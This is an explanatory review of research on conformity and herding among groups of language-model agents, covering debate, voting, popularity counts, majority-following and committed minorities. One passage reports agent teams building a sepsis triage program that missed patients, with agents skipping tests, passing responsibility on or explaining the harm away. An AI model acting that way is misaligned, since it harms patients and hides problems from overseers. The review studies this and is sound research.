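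Discussion helped the agents most when all three started with different wrong answers, raising their average score by 17.7 points. When all three started with the right answer, discussion lowered it by 10.5 points. This pattern could occur even if bad arguments weren't especially persuasive, because an agent with a perfect score can only lose points by changing its answer, while one with a low score has plenty of room to improve.

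### Keeping one's own suspect and adding another

An agent can follow a group without giving up its own view. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) found this in *POIROT* when they asked the agents in a failed system which part had caused the failure. In one test, twelve agents that had worked together on financial trading each wrote a report on their own and the others' behaviour. Each then voted privately for one or more of 15 possible culprits, or for none.

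The group of agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the culprit in 85 per cent of cases when they voted without reading one another's reports, but in only 36 per cent when they read all the reports first. For GPT-OSS 120B, accuracy fell from 83 to 34 per cent. Most reports mentioned that a data feed in the system contained financial results from the future, which was conspicuous but harmless. After reading the reports, many agents added the analyst that used this feed to their list of suspects. In 82 per cent of GPT-OSS 120B's votes, the agent kept the true culprit and added a component that wasn't at fault.

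Suppose seven of the twelve agents had voted for the culprit and five for nobody. If all twelve then also vote for the analyst, the analyst wins by twelve votes to seven. A conformity test that counted only abandoned right answers would not detect this error, because all seven agents still vote for the culprit.

The trading agents' votes still contained their private evidence, but the suspect they had all read about outweighed it when a program added up the votes. An observer who discounted that suspect might still have found the culprit. In a classical cascade, by contrast, nobody can recover an agent's private evidence from its verdict.

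The design probably encouraged this hedging, because agents could name several suspects and the shared summary listed every component that more than one agent had flagged. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the reports led agents to name what looked unusual instead of what had caused the failure. On two other benchmarks that lacked such an obvious false lead, sharing the reports made agents agree more but didn't significantly change the group's accuracy.

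### What agents decide, say and believe about one another

Agents can also agree publicly on something that most of them rejected in private. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, people go along with a norm they privately reject because they wrongly think others support it. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in 480 workplace decisions, such as whether a bank should approve, block or review a suspicious transfer.

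Four copies of a model first decided privately. Each then read comments hinting that the group favoured a wrong option, made a public decision, and estimated what the others had decided privately. Finally, each saw the others' actual private decisions and chose again. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | Private decisions right | Public decisions right | Right after seeing private decisions | Wrong about others' private majority |
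|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 80.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 55.6% |

Across the nine models, between 10 and 47 per cent of groups went from at least three correct private decisions to at most one correct public decision. Neutral comments did much less damage for most models, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the fall in correct decisions.

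It is less clear that agents' false beliefs about their peers caused the public errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash was wrong about its peers more often than Qwen2.5-7B, but its public accuracy fell much less. The researchers wrote the comments, so an agent that believed them would misjudge its peers even if it reasoned well. Seeing their peers' private decisions restored accuracy in most models, but those decisions were usually right, so an agent could have recovered by copying them.

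### Errors that nobody checks

A team can also let an error through without anyone being persuaded of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. In one condition a single agent did all the work, and in the other a manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't message one another.

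The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis patients than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, and only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. Some passed responsibility to another agent or explained the harm away. Each agent could do its own part properly without any of them taking charge of the whole program.

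Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much of the single agent's advantage these behaviours explained. Across all the models, the advantage was 24 points. It fell to 18 points after they accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, to 17 after they added whether anyone had noticed harm, and to 4 after they added whether anyone had tried to fix it. Failing to act on a known problem therefore seems to have mattered more than failing to look for one.

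This analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The language model that labelled them also had access to each program's performance results, which could have influenced its labels. In a second task, recommending news articles, the teams again did worse on safety, but the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help in either task.

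### When does discussion help?

Discussion is more likely to help if agents can check an answer instead of just comparing opinions. Being able to check isn't enough, though, as the Qwen agents' arithmetic shows. In Pitre and colleagues' experiments, access to documents reduced failures, but increasing the group from three to seven agents didn't. *When Debate Helps* (2026) builds checking into the prompt by telling each agent to identify the agreement or disagreement that matters most for correctness before it answers again.

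Discussion can also let agents share evidence that only some of them hold, which a vote can't do. Suppose five agents review a loan application, and four find mildly favourable signs while the fifth finds a forged bank statement. A vote would approve the loan by four to one, but a discussion could lead all five to reject it. *Debate or Vote* gave every agent the same question and no private evidence, so it didn't test this advantage. According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, earlier research found the clearest benefits of debate when some participants knew things that others didn't.

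The agents still have to mention what they know. In the card puzzle, Tak and colleagues tracked cards that only one member had initially selected. People almost always brought these cards up early, whereas agents often settled on an answer without mentioning them.

Differences between agents help if they lead to different starting answers. Tak and colleagues found that groups with several models improved more on average, but the number of distinct initial answers accounted for the whole benefit. These groups were also more likely to lose the best initial answer. Giving copies of one model different roles had mixed results in *Debate or Vote*. On medical questions, two rounds of discussion among agents with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for a plain vote, a difference of five questions. On school mathematics, discussion scored 80.3 per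 cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the vote.

A group gains little from being large and varied if everyone listens to the same few members. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* for a simplified model in which agents repeatedly average the opinions they read. If attention is concentrated sharply enough on one dominant pair, the group is worth at most eight independent opinions, however many agents take part.

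## Do popularity counts drive agent populations away from their own judgement?

When agents in a large population see only a count of earlier choices, each choice raises the count the next agent sees, so an option that gets ahead by luck may keep its lead. Ordinary sales records can't show how often this happens, because a hit may be better than its rivals and nobody can rerun history to check.

### Music Lab

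Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several copies of the same market. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers. Visitors could play any song, rate it and then download it for free.

Salganik and colleagues assigned each visitor at random to one of nine copies of the market, which they called worlds. In the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, called influence worlds, they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and each world developed separately. Each influence world had about 700 visitors and the independent world had about 1,400, according to the paper's supplement.

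The experiment ran twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their popularity visible. The second time, the influence worlds listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to miss.

A song's share of downloads in the independent world indicates its appeal to people who can't see one another's choices. Appeal alone didn't decide success in the eight influence worlds. The song "Lockdown" came first in one world and 40th in another, according to Salganik's book *Bit by Bit*. Appeal still mattered, since the most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well. The ordered list made success more unequal and less predictable.

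Salganik and colleagues describe this behaviour as "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" information cascades. Unlike agents in a cascade, Music Lab's visitors could still listen to a song and decide that they didn't like it. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) argues that the counts affected only which songs people played. Its model assumes that a song's chance of being downloaded after someone plays it never changes, and it came close to reproducing the observed inequality and unpredictability. On this account, the influence was informational, in that people took a high count as a sign that a song was worth trying, but the count didn't make them like it.

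### Why the count has to change

Experiments with a scripted majority can show that a wrong answer influences an agent, but not that the error would last, because every new participant sees the same full majority. In a live sequence, each agent that resists shrinks the majority the next agent sees.

According to van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), a worse option can stay ahead only if the chance that the next person chooses it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose only 15 per cent of people would choose an option without seeing others' choices, but by luck it gets 95 per cent of early choices. If later people settle halfway between their own preference and the crowd's, 55 per cent of the next group will choose it. If that group is as large as the first, the option's share of all choices falls to 75 per cent. The group after that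 sees a smaller majority, so fewer of them choose the option, and its lead eventually disappears even though the count influenced everyone.

The wrong majorities in Asch's experiments fail this test, because participants followed even a unanimous one only about a third of the time. Van de Rijt concludes that real people answering in turn would soon have returned to choosing the correct line.

Even a low average, such as the 13.3 per cent conformity rate that Soffer and colleagues found among language models, can hide a few questions on which nearly every copy of a model switches its answer. On those questions, an error could sustain itself. A live popularity count tests this directly, because the error lasts only if the agents' own choices keep it going.

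### The experiment with AI agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment in October 2026 with 13 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Gemma models. It used 48 newly generated songs, so that no model could know a song's popularity from training, and showed the models only titles and lyrics.

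Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of all 48 songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent acted.

For each of the 13 models, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents. In all sixteen influence worlds, agents saw the counts both when they picked titles and when they judged the lyrics. Eight of these worlds had weak influence, with the titles in random order, and the other eight had strong influence, with the titles listed from most to least recommended.

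### Measuring divergence and unpredictability

Hashemi and colleagues calculate each song's market share, which is its proportion of all the recommendations in a world. They use these shares to measure how far an influence world has moved from the independent one and how much the influence worlds differ from one another.

The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(i) is song i's share in an influence world and a(i) its share in the independent world, the divergence is

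D = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i)/a(i)),

added up over all the songs. It is zero if the two sets of shares are identical, and it grows most when a song that few agents recommended independently becomes a hit. The researchers add half a recommendation to every song's count first, so that the formula never divides by zero.

Unpredictability, U, is the difference in a song's market share between two influence worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. To get a baseline for how much two worlds would differ by chance alone, the researchers randomly split the independent world into two halves of 720 agents, repeat this a thousand times, and average the differences between the halves.

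Suppose there are only two songs, and in the independent world song A gets 60 per cent of recommendations and song B gets 40 per cent. The table shows two possible outcomes for a pair of influence worlds.

| | Share of song A in world 1 | Share of song A in world 2 | Average divergence | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both worlds favour A | 90% | 90% | 0.23 | 0 |
| The worlds favour different songs | 90% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.70 |

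In the first row, the popularity counts exaggerated a preference the agents already had. In the second, the winner depended on what happened by chance early in each world. The average divergence is similar in both rows, so only unpredictability distinguishes the two cases.

The agents had no correct answer to find, so following the count wasn't necessarily a mistake. An agent asked what it would recommend to others could reasonably treat earlier recommendations as evidence of what others like. But if the same agents, given the same songs, produce different winners in different worlds, the counts can't be a reliable guide to the population's taste.

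### How far the agents moved

All 13 models diverged significantly from their independent choices under both weak and strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues applied the same formulas to the original Music Lab data and found that, on average, the models diverged about nine times as much as humans under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence.

Under strong influence, the models' average divergence was 1.19, which implies about 0.3 for people. With natural logarithms, agents would produce a divergence of 1.19 if they ignored songs that had made up 70 per cent of the independent market and divided their recommendations among the rest in the usual proportions. The equivalent figure for people is about 26 per cent.

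The gap in unpredictability was smaller. The models averaged 0.0239 under strong influence, while Krumme and colleagues list 0.0127 for humans in the original experiment. Making two typical AI worlds match would require moving 57 per cent of the recommendations in one of them to different songs, compared with 30 per cent of downloads for two human worlds and 7 per cent of recommendations for two halves of an independent AI world. Part of the models' larger divergence was therefore probably a shift that all eight worlds shared.

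Individual models also varied widely around these averages. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence. More capable models generally diverged less.

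Hashemi and colleagues tested how much early luck mattered by comparing two predictors of a song's success. One was its market share in the independent world, which they call its intrinsic appeal. The other was its share among the first 30 agents in the same influence world. The table gives each predictor's correlation with popularity, where 1 is a perfect match. For the early choices, popularity is measured only among all later agents.

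| Population | Appeal, weak influence | Early choices, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | Early choices, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Early agents' choices predicted later agents' choices better than the model's own recommendations did in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. The size of the gap matters more than the number of models. GPT-5's early agents mostly chose songs that GPT-5 agents liked anyway, so both measures correlate strongly with later choices. Under strong influence, later Gemma 3 4B agents reproduced the first 30 agents' preferences almost exactly, although these had little to do with what the model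 recommended on its own.

The low human figure under weak influence should be read with some caution, because the early downloads were too few to predict much. People in those worlds downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each, so the first 30 visitors would have made only about 36 downloads among 48 songs, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

### Did the worlds correct themselves?

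A lucky early lead does less harm if later agents undo it. To test for this in the Music Lab data, Van de Rijt split each influence world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and correlated the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent world. A higher correlation in the later half means that later downloads are correcting the early ranking.

This happened in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Hashemi and colleagues calculated that the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence, where the songs were in random order, and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence, where they were listed by popularity. Even a world without influence wouldn't reach 1, because a limited number of downloads gives a noisy ranking. Van de Rijt estimated that independent visitors in the later halves would have produced correlations of about 0.79 in the weak condition and 0.75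 in the strong one. The correction was therefore nearly complete under weak influence and still under way under strong influence.

The AI worlds showed no such pattern. Some moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and under strong influence the changes averaged close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues call these "runaway cascades", meaning lasting departures that depend on early history and don't reliably correct themselves. They use "cascade" more loosely than economic theory does, since appeal still had some influence on popularity in every population.

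A change near zero can also mean there was little to correct. GPT-5's worlds stayed fairly close to its independent choices throughout, so they had less room to improve than GPT-4o mini's. The result is most worrying for models like Gemma 3 4B, whose later agents had plenty to correct but repeated the early ranking.

Van de Rijt suggests that the human worlds recovered because early visitors tended to download the better songs among those they tried. These visitors faced 48 unknown songs, tried a few and often missed the best ones, but their downloads gradually made the counts a useful guide for later visitors. This explanation assumes that people judged a song for themselves once they had heard it, as Krumme and colleagues believe they did.

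The AI agents may have lacked this safeguard, because they saw the counts again while judging the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that agents were more likely both to pick a popular song and to judge it favourably. Their main measures combine the two effects, but a further test shows that limiting agents to the lyrics of four songs contributed to the divergence. Raising the limit to twelve reduced average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability fell only from 0.0239 to 0.0201, so the worlds still drifted apart.

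People have also recovered from much worse starts than chance usually produces. In a 2008 follow-up to Music Lab, Salganik and Watts reversed the counts partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular, and so on down the ranking. Van de Rijt examined the 20 pairs in which this gave the less appealing song the lead. That lead shrank in every pair, although the experiment ended before all the more appealing songs had overtaken the other song in their pair. Reversing the counts for AI agents would test self-correction more severely than waiting for a bad start to occur by chance.

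### How fair is the comparison with people?

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark because they had no human group doing the same task as the agents. People listened to music and chose what to download for themselves, whereas agents read lyrics and chose what to recommend. The agents always assessed four songs, close to the human averages of 3.8 and 3.6 in the two experiments. But according to the supplement to the 2006 paper, the median visitor played only one song and downloaded none.

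Some of these differences may exaggerate the gap. Even without seeing any counts, the models concentrated on a few songs more than people did. Their independent worlds had an average Gini coefficient of 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people, where 0 means all songs have equal shares and a value close to 1 means one song takes everything. Songs that a model almost never recommends independently can produce a very large divergence if they become hits, and the human market had fewer such songs.

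Other differences may make the gap look smaller than it is. People tend to click on songs near the top of a list whatever their popularity, so some of their apparent herding under strong influence was probably a response to position. Most of the models showed little preference for the top of the list when the order was random. Hashemi and colleagues point out that seeing counts might strengthen that preference in agents, and that listing the songs from least to most popular would show whether it does. Position can't explain the results under weak influence, because every agent saw the titles in a new random order.

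Each population also ran on a single model, so its agents differed only in their personas. If all the agents respond to a count in much the same way, few will resist it and start a correction. A population that mixes several models, or agents and people, might behave differently. The agents had no reward for accuracy, couldn't discuss their choices and acted only once. The 720 agents in a world may be too few for a slow correction to show, so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI worlds would never have recovered.

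## Do large groups of agents converge when no answer is correct?

The agents choosing songs could reasonably treat a high count as a sign of quality. To measure the influence of a majority by itself, researchers have agents choose between equally good options, such as the letters k and z. An agent that sees thirty others choose k learns nothing about which letter is better, because neither is. It might still have a reason to choose k if it is rewarded for matching the others. Without such a reward, neither evidence nor self-interest can explain why an agent follows the majority.

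### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families a choice between two letters, neither of them correct. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Half of the agents start with one letter and half with the other. A program picks an agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, under random names, with the letter each supports. The prompt calls the other agents "your friends" and asks which opinion the agent wants to support. It offers no reward, doesn't ask for agreement and leaves out the agent's own earlier choice. The answer becomes the agent's new letter, and the program picks another agent.

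The options have to be meaningless because models prefer some words to others. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models strongly favoured "yes". Even single letters produced slight preferences, which the researchers cancelled out by swapping the two letters at random during each run.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in all 20 runs, within an average of ten updates per agent. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

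To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how one agent's choice depends on the state of the group. They describe that state by m, the share of agents supporting the first letter minus the share supporting the second. An even split gives m = 0, a 60–40 split gives 0.2 and unanimity gives 1 or −1. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent picks the first letter closely follows the curve

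P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The only number that differs between models is β, the majority force. At β = 0, an agent chooses at random whatever the others do. The larger β is, the more reliably the agent picks the more popular letter.

A majority grows if it attracts a larger share of new choices than it already has, which is the condition that van de Rijt gave for a lasting lead. With β = 0.8, a 60 per cent majority attracts 58 per cent of new choices, so it shrinks. With β = 1.5, it attracts 65 per cent and grows. It stops growing when the two shares are equal, which happens when

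m = tanh(βm).

If β is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. If β is above 1, the even split is unstable and there are two more solutions, one for each letter. For β = 1.5, those solutions are m = ±0.86, so about 93 per cent of agents end up with the same letter.

Unanimity requires a stronger force. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the opposite letter with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or about 5 per cent for β = 1.5, so two or three agents in a group of 50 would dissent each time everyone updated. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group of N agents quickly becomes unanimous if β is above ½ ln N, the point at which this probability falls to about one in N. That threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Below it, the group becomes unanimous only by a rare coincidence, and the expected wait grows exponentially with group size.

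### How large can the group be?

For most of these models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, while the force required for unanimity rose. The two are equal at what De Marzo and colleagues call the critical group size, which they put at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above the requirement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested, so its critical size is higher than that.

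These figures are estimates from the fitted curves, not the largest groups the researchers saw agree. The time to agreement did rise steeply for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o near the estimated limits, but the researchers ran their test of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents only once. In another simulation, 150 Llama 3 70B agents had to agree or split up according to their letters. The group kept splitting until smaller groups, such as one of 25 agents, stayed together.

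The study compares these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose because the agents only read a list and had no relationships to maintain.

All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may not weaken in the same way. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured the force for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500, and found that it stayed about the same or rose slightly as the group grew. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the later one used real opinions instead of letters and described the other group members as AI agents instead of friends. Even a constant force wouldn't guarantee unanimity at every size, because the force required rises from 1.96 at 50 agents to 3.11 at 500.

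### Agreeing on a name

Agents can also converge without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents play a naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games, including what its partners chose, but the prompt doesn't mention a wider population.

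Following others makes sense here because no letter is better in itself, and past partners' choices are evidence of what the next partner will choose. In groups of 24 with ten letters to choose from, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B settled on a single letter within 15 rounds. Llama 2 70B agents took longer. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters won far more often than others, though each should win equally often if all were equally attractive. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. On their first turn, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. Agents nearly always kept their letter if it matched their partner's and switched if it didn't.

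Agents began to favour M over Q after two failures in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match its partner both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third turn, agents overall chose M 56 per cent of the time. Later agents were then more likely to succeed with M, so its lead grew.

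Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that agents lack when tested in isolation, but they tested isolated agents only without memory. The bias lies in how a single agent responds to particular histories, so testing one agent on a history and its mirror image would reveal it without running a group.

Ashery and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024 in their *Science Advances* study. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues ran a similar game in *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) with newer models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 5 families. The agents in this later study chose among meaningless five-letter labels and received no reward for matching. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that started with empty memories still agreed on a label, which varied from run to run.

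Minegishi and colleagues then mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family and filled each agent's memory with the label assigned to its model. In all seven families, the most capable model's label won most often. With only two models, the larger one's label won 67 per cent of runs in the GPT-5 family and 81 per cent in the Claude 5 family. When three similarly sized models came from different families, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of runs, not far from the 33 per cent expected by chance.

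The winning label was no better than the others. Larger models tend to pick the most common label in their memory more consistently, so other agents' labels change their output less. A designer who adds one strong model to a group of cheaper ones may therefore also be choosing the group's conventions. These tests used groups of at most 24 agents, so they don't show whether current models also agree in groups of thousands.

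### A slight bias becomes a certain outcome

How often a group settles on a given word can depend on the group's size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with the naming game and eleven pairs of socially sensitive words, such as "her" and "his". Running thousands of language-model agents would have been expensive, so they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities, and the results closely matched direct runs with language-model agents.

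Interaction sometimes strengthened agents' existing preferences, sometimes reversed them and sometimes created new ones. For example, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but larger groups chose "African" more often.

| Number of GPT-4o agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
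|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, chance early choices can lead the agents to agree on either word before a slight bias toward one has much effect. In a large group, chance averages out, and the same bias determines the result of nearly every run. A developer who tested ten agents a few times might see mixed results and assume the outcome is random, then deploy a thousand agents that always make the same choice. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

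Larger groups in the earlier letter experiment had more trouble agreeing, but groups in the naming game almost always agreed, whatever their size. Flint and colleagues point out that agents in the letter experiment saw the whole population, while agents in the naming game saw only recent partners. The text a naming game agent has to read therefore doesn't get longer as the group grows. There were exceptions, such as large groups of Llama agents, which often failed to agree on "old" or "young".

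### Staying with an opinion that the agents disfavour

Agents often do have a preference, and a majority can outweigh it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from immigration policy to cats and dogs. They added a bias h to the earlier curve:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

A positive h means that the model leans towards the first opinion. If this bias is small enough for a given majority force, β, a group can still hold the second opinion for a very long time. With β = 2, this is possible if an agent facing an even split would choose the first opinion less than about 74 per cent of the time. With β = 3, the limit rises to about 93 per cent, so a strong majority force can preserve an opinion that agents would rarely choose if the group were evenly split.

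In one pair, the opposing positions were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always moved towards self-identification. When 70 per cent started in favour of biological classification, groups moved in either direction. When 90 per cent did, almost every group stayed with it. On energy, groups using the same model always returned to "renewable energy", however large the initial majority for "fossil fuels". The researchers calculated that groups could remain stuck on the disfavoured side for more than 60 per cent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini.

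De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. The term covers any departure from the side a group would choose from an even start, so it would also apply to a group that settled on pasta when it would otherwise have chosen pizza. The agents replied with only a label, and the researchers turned off or minimised reasoning in the models that offered it. In the main tests, the researchers also created the opposing majority themselves, so conformity kept the group on that side but did not bring it there.

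### Committed minorities

Agents that never change their answer can supply that first push. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents changed sides and didn't change back when the 35 left. For renewable energy, even 225 opponents that never changed their answer had no lasting effect.

Thirty-five out of 85 is a large minority, but the study reports that fewer than 10 per cent is enough for some opinions. Stubborn agents affect the others only through what the others see, so a few that post very often might have the same effect as many.

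In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues let a whole group agree on one letter before adding committed agents that always used the other. In one group of 48 Llama 3 70B agents, about one committed agent (2 per cent) was enough to change the convention. Llama 2 70B needed as much as 67 per cent. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent. The share needed also depends on which letter the group currently uses. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their less favoured letter even without committed agents.

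Opinion can also shift gradually, without a tipping point. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) added a component that tracked each agent's belief as a number and controlled how easily it changed. As the share of committed agents rose from 5 to 40 per cent, the other agents' average opinion shifted smoothly. Sudden reversals may therefore depend partly on making agents choose between two labels without recording how confident they are.

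### Predicting what spreads through a network

One curve could describe all the agents choosing letters because they all saw practically the same list. Itkin (2026) argues in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that this makes a large population easy to simulate. If every agent responds to the same overall figure, a simple rule fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand responses can replace the language model, and the error shrinks as the population grows. But the error may not shrink at all if agents see only their own contacts.

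*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* studies post-sharing in networks of 1,000 agents running on a small Mistral model. Each agent sees only how many of its contacts have shared a post. The paper uses the term "information cascade" for the spread of a post, whether or not agents ignore private evidence.

The measured probability that an agent would share a post was at most 1 per cent when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, and between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Many older models of social spreading would predict the same response in both cases, because they assume that a person joins in once a fixed fraction of their contacts has done so.

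The number of sharers needed to give an agent an even chance of joining in wasn't fixed either. It was about six or seven for agents with 20 contacts and between 12 and 18 for agents with 152 contacts.

An agent also reconsiders a post whenever another contact shares it. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of sharing at each of five exposures would have a 41 per cent chance of sharing at least once. The study therefore recorded how agents responded to every combination of sharers and contacts that could occur, and calculated the combined effect of repeated exposure. The resulting predictions closely matched simulations with live agents.

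Averaging the responses of agents with few contacts and agents with many gave much worse predictions. On a sparse network, a post supporting gun rights could spread from 1.6 per cent of agents to 73 per cent. Agents with three contacts shared the post 82 per cent of the time after one contact had shared it, but the average curve put this figure at 45 per cent and did not predict the spread.

Measuring every combination for one model and four posts took about two million queries per post. The agents had no memory, and their instructions told them to maximise engagement, which gave them a reason to share what was already popular. Agents with more detailed instructions or longer histories would need more measurements.

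Local majorities can also prevent a group from agreeing. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents with competing incentives chose colours after seeing their neighbours' choices. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral Large followed their neighbours especially closely. When groups of Mistral agents failed to agree, most agents were surrounded by neighbours who had chosen the same colour, so they had little reason to switch.

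### When is agreement useful?

Convergence helps when agents benefit from matching and any shared choice will do. For example, a team of coding agents needs one date format and can settle on it without a manager. But following a majority is only a small part of working together. In *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results don't show agents can already cooperate on complex tasks.

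The same tendency does harm when one option is better. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. Agents can also converge on false claims. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated up to 10,000 agents and found that populations running on four of eight models confidently adopted such claims.

In other situations, agents do better when they choose differently from one another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) considers agents that compete for limited resources such as charging slots and network bandwidth. If they all choose the same slot, most have to wait, much like the agents that crowded onto one of two identical roads.

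A convention that was harmless at first can cause problems when circumstances change. In a classical information cascade, one piece of contrary public evidence may be enough to make agents use their own signals again. Agreement based on majority force may be harder to undo because it never depended on evidence. The Gemma agents kept their new position after the agents that imposed it were gone.

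## Why do language models defer, and do more capable ones defer less?

Researchers have proposed four main causes of deference among AI agents. A language model may treat other agents' answers as evidence, have little confidence in its own answer, copy an answer from its context, or have learned to agree because training rewarded agreement. Several of these causes may act at once. For example, a model that treats other agents' answers as evidence should defer more when it is unsure of its own.

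### Confidence in one's own answer

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had GPT-4o mini answer multiple-choice questions alone and recorded the probability it gave each option. The model then answered again after seeing a peer's answer, which was the model's own second choice, its last choice or a random option.

The model changed its answer 48 per cent of the time when the peer named the model's second choice and 29 per cent when the peer named its last. It switched most often when it had given its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. It adopted its second choice in 9 per cent of cases on easy science questions, which it got right 93 per cent of the time alone, and in 58 per cent of cases on graduate-level science questions, which it got right 35 per cent of the time.

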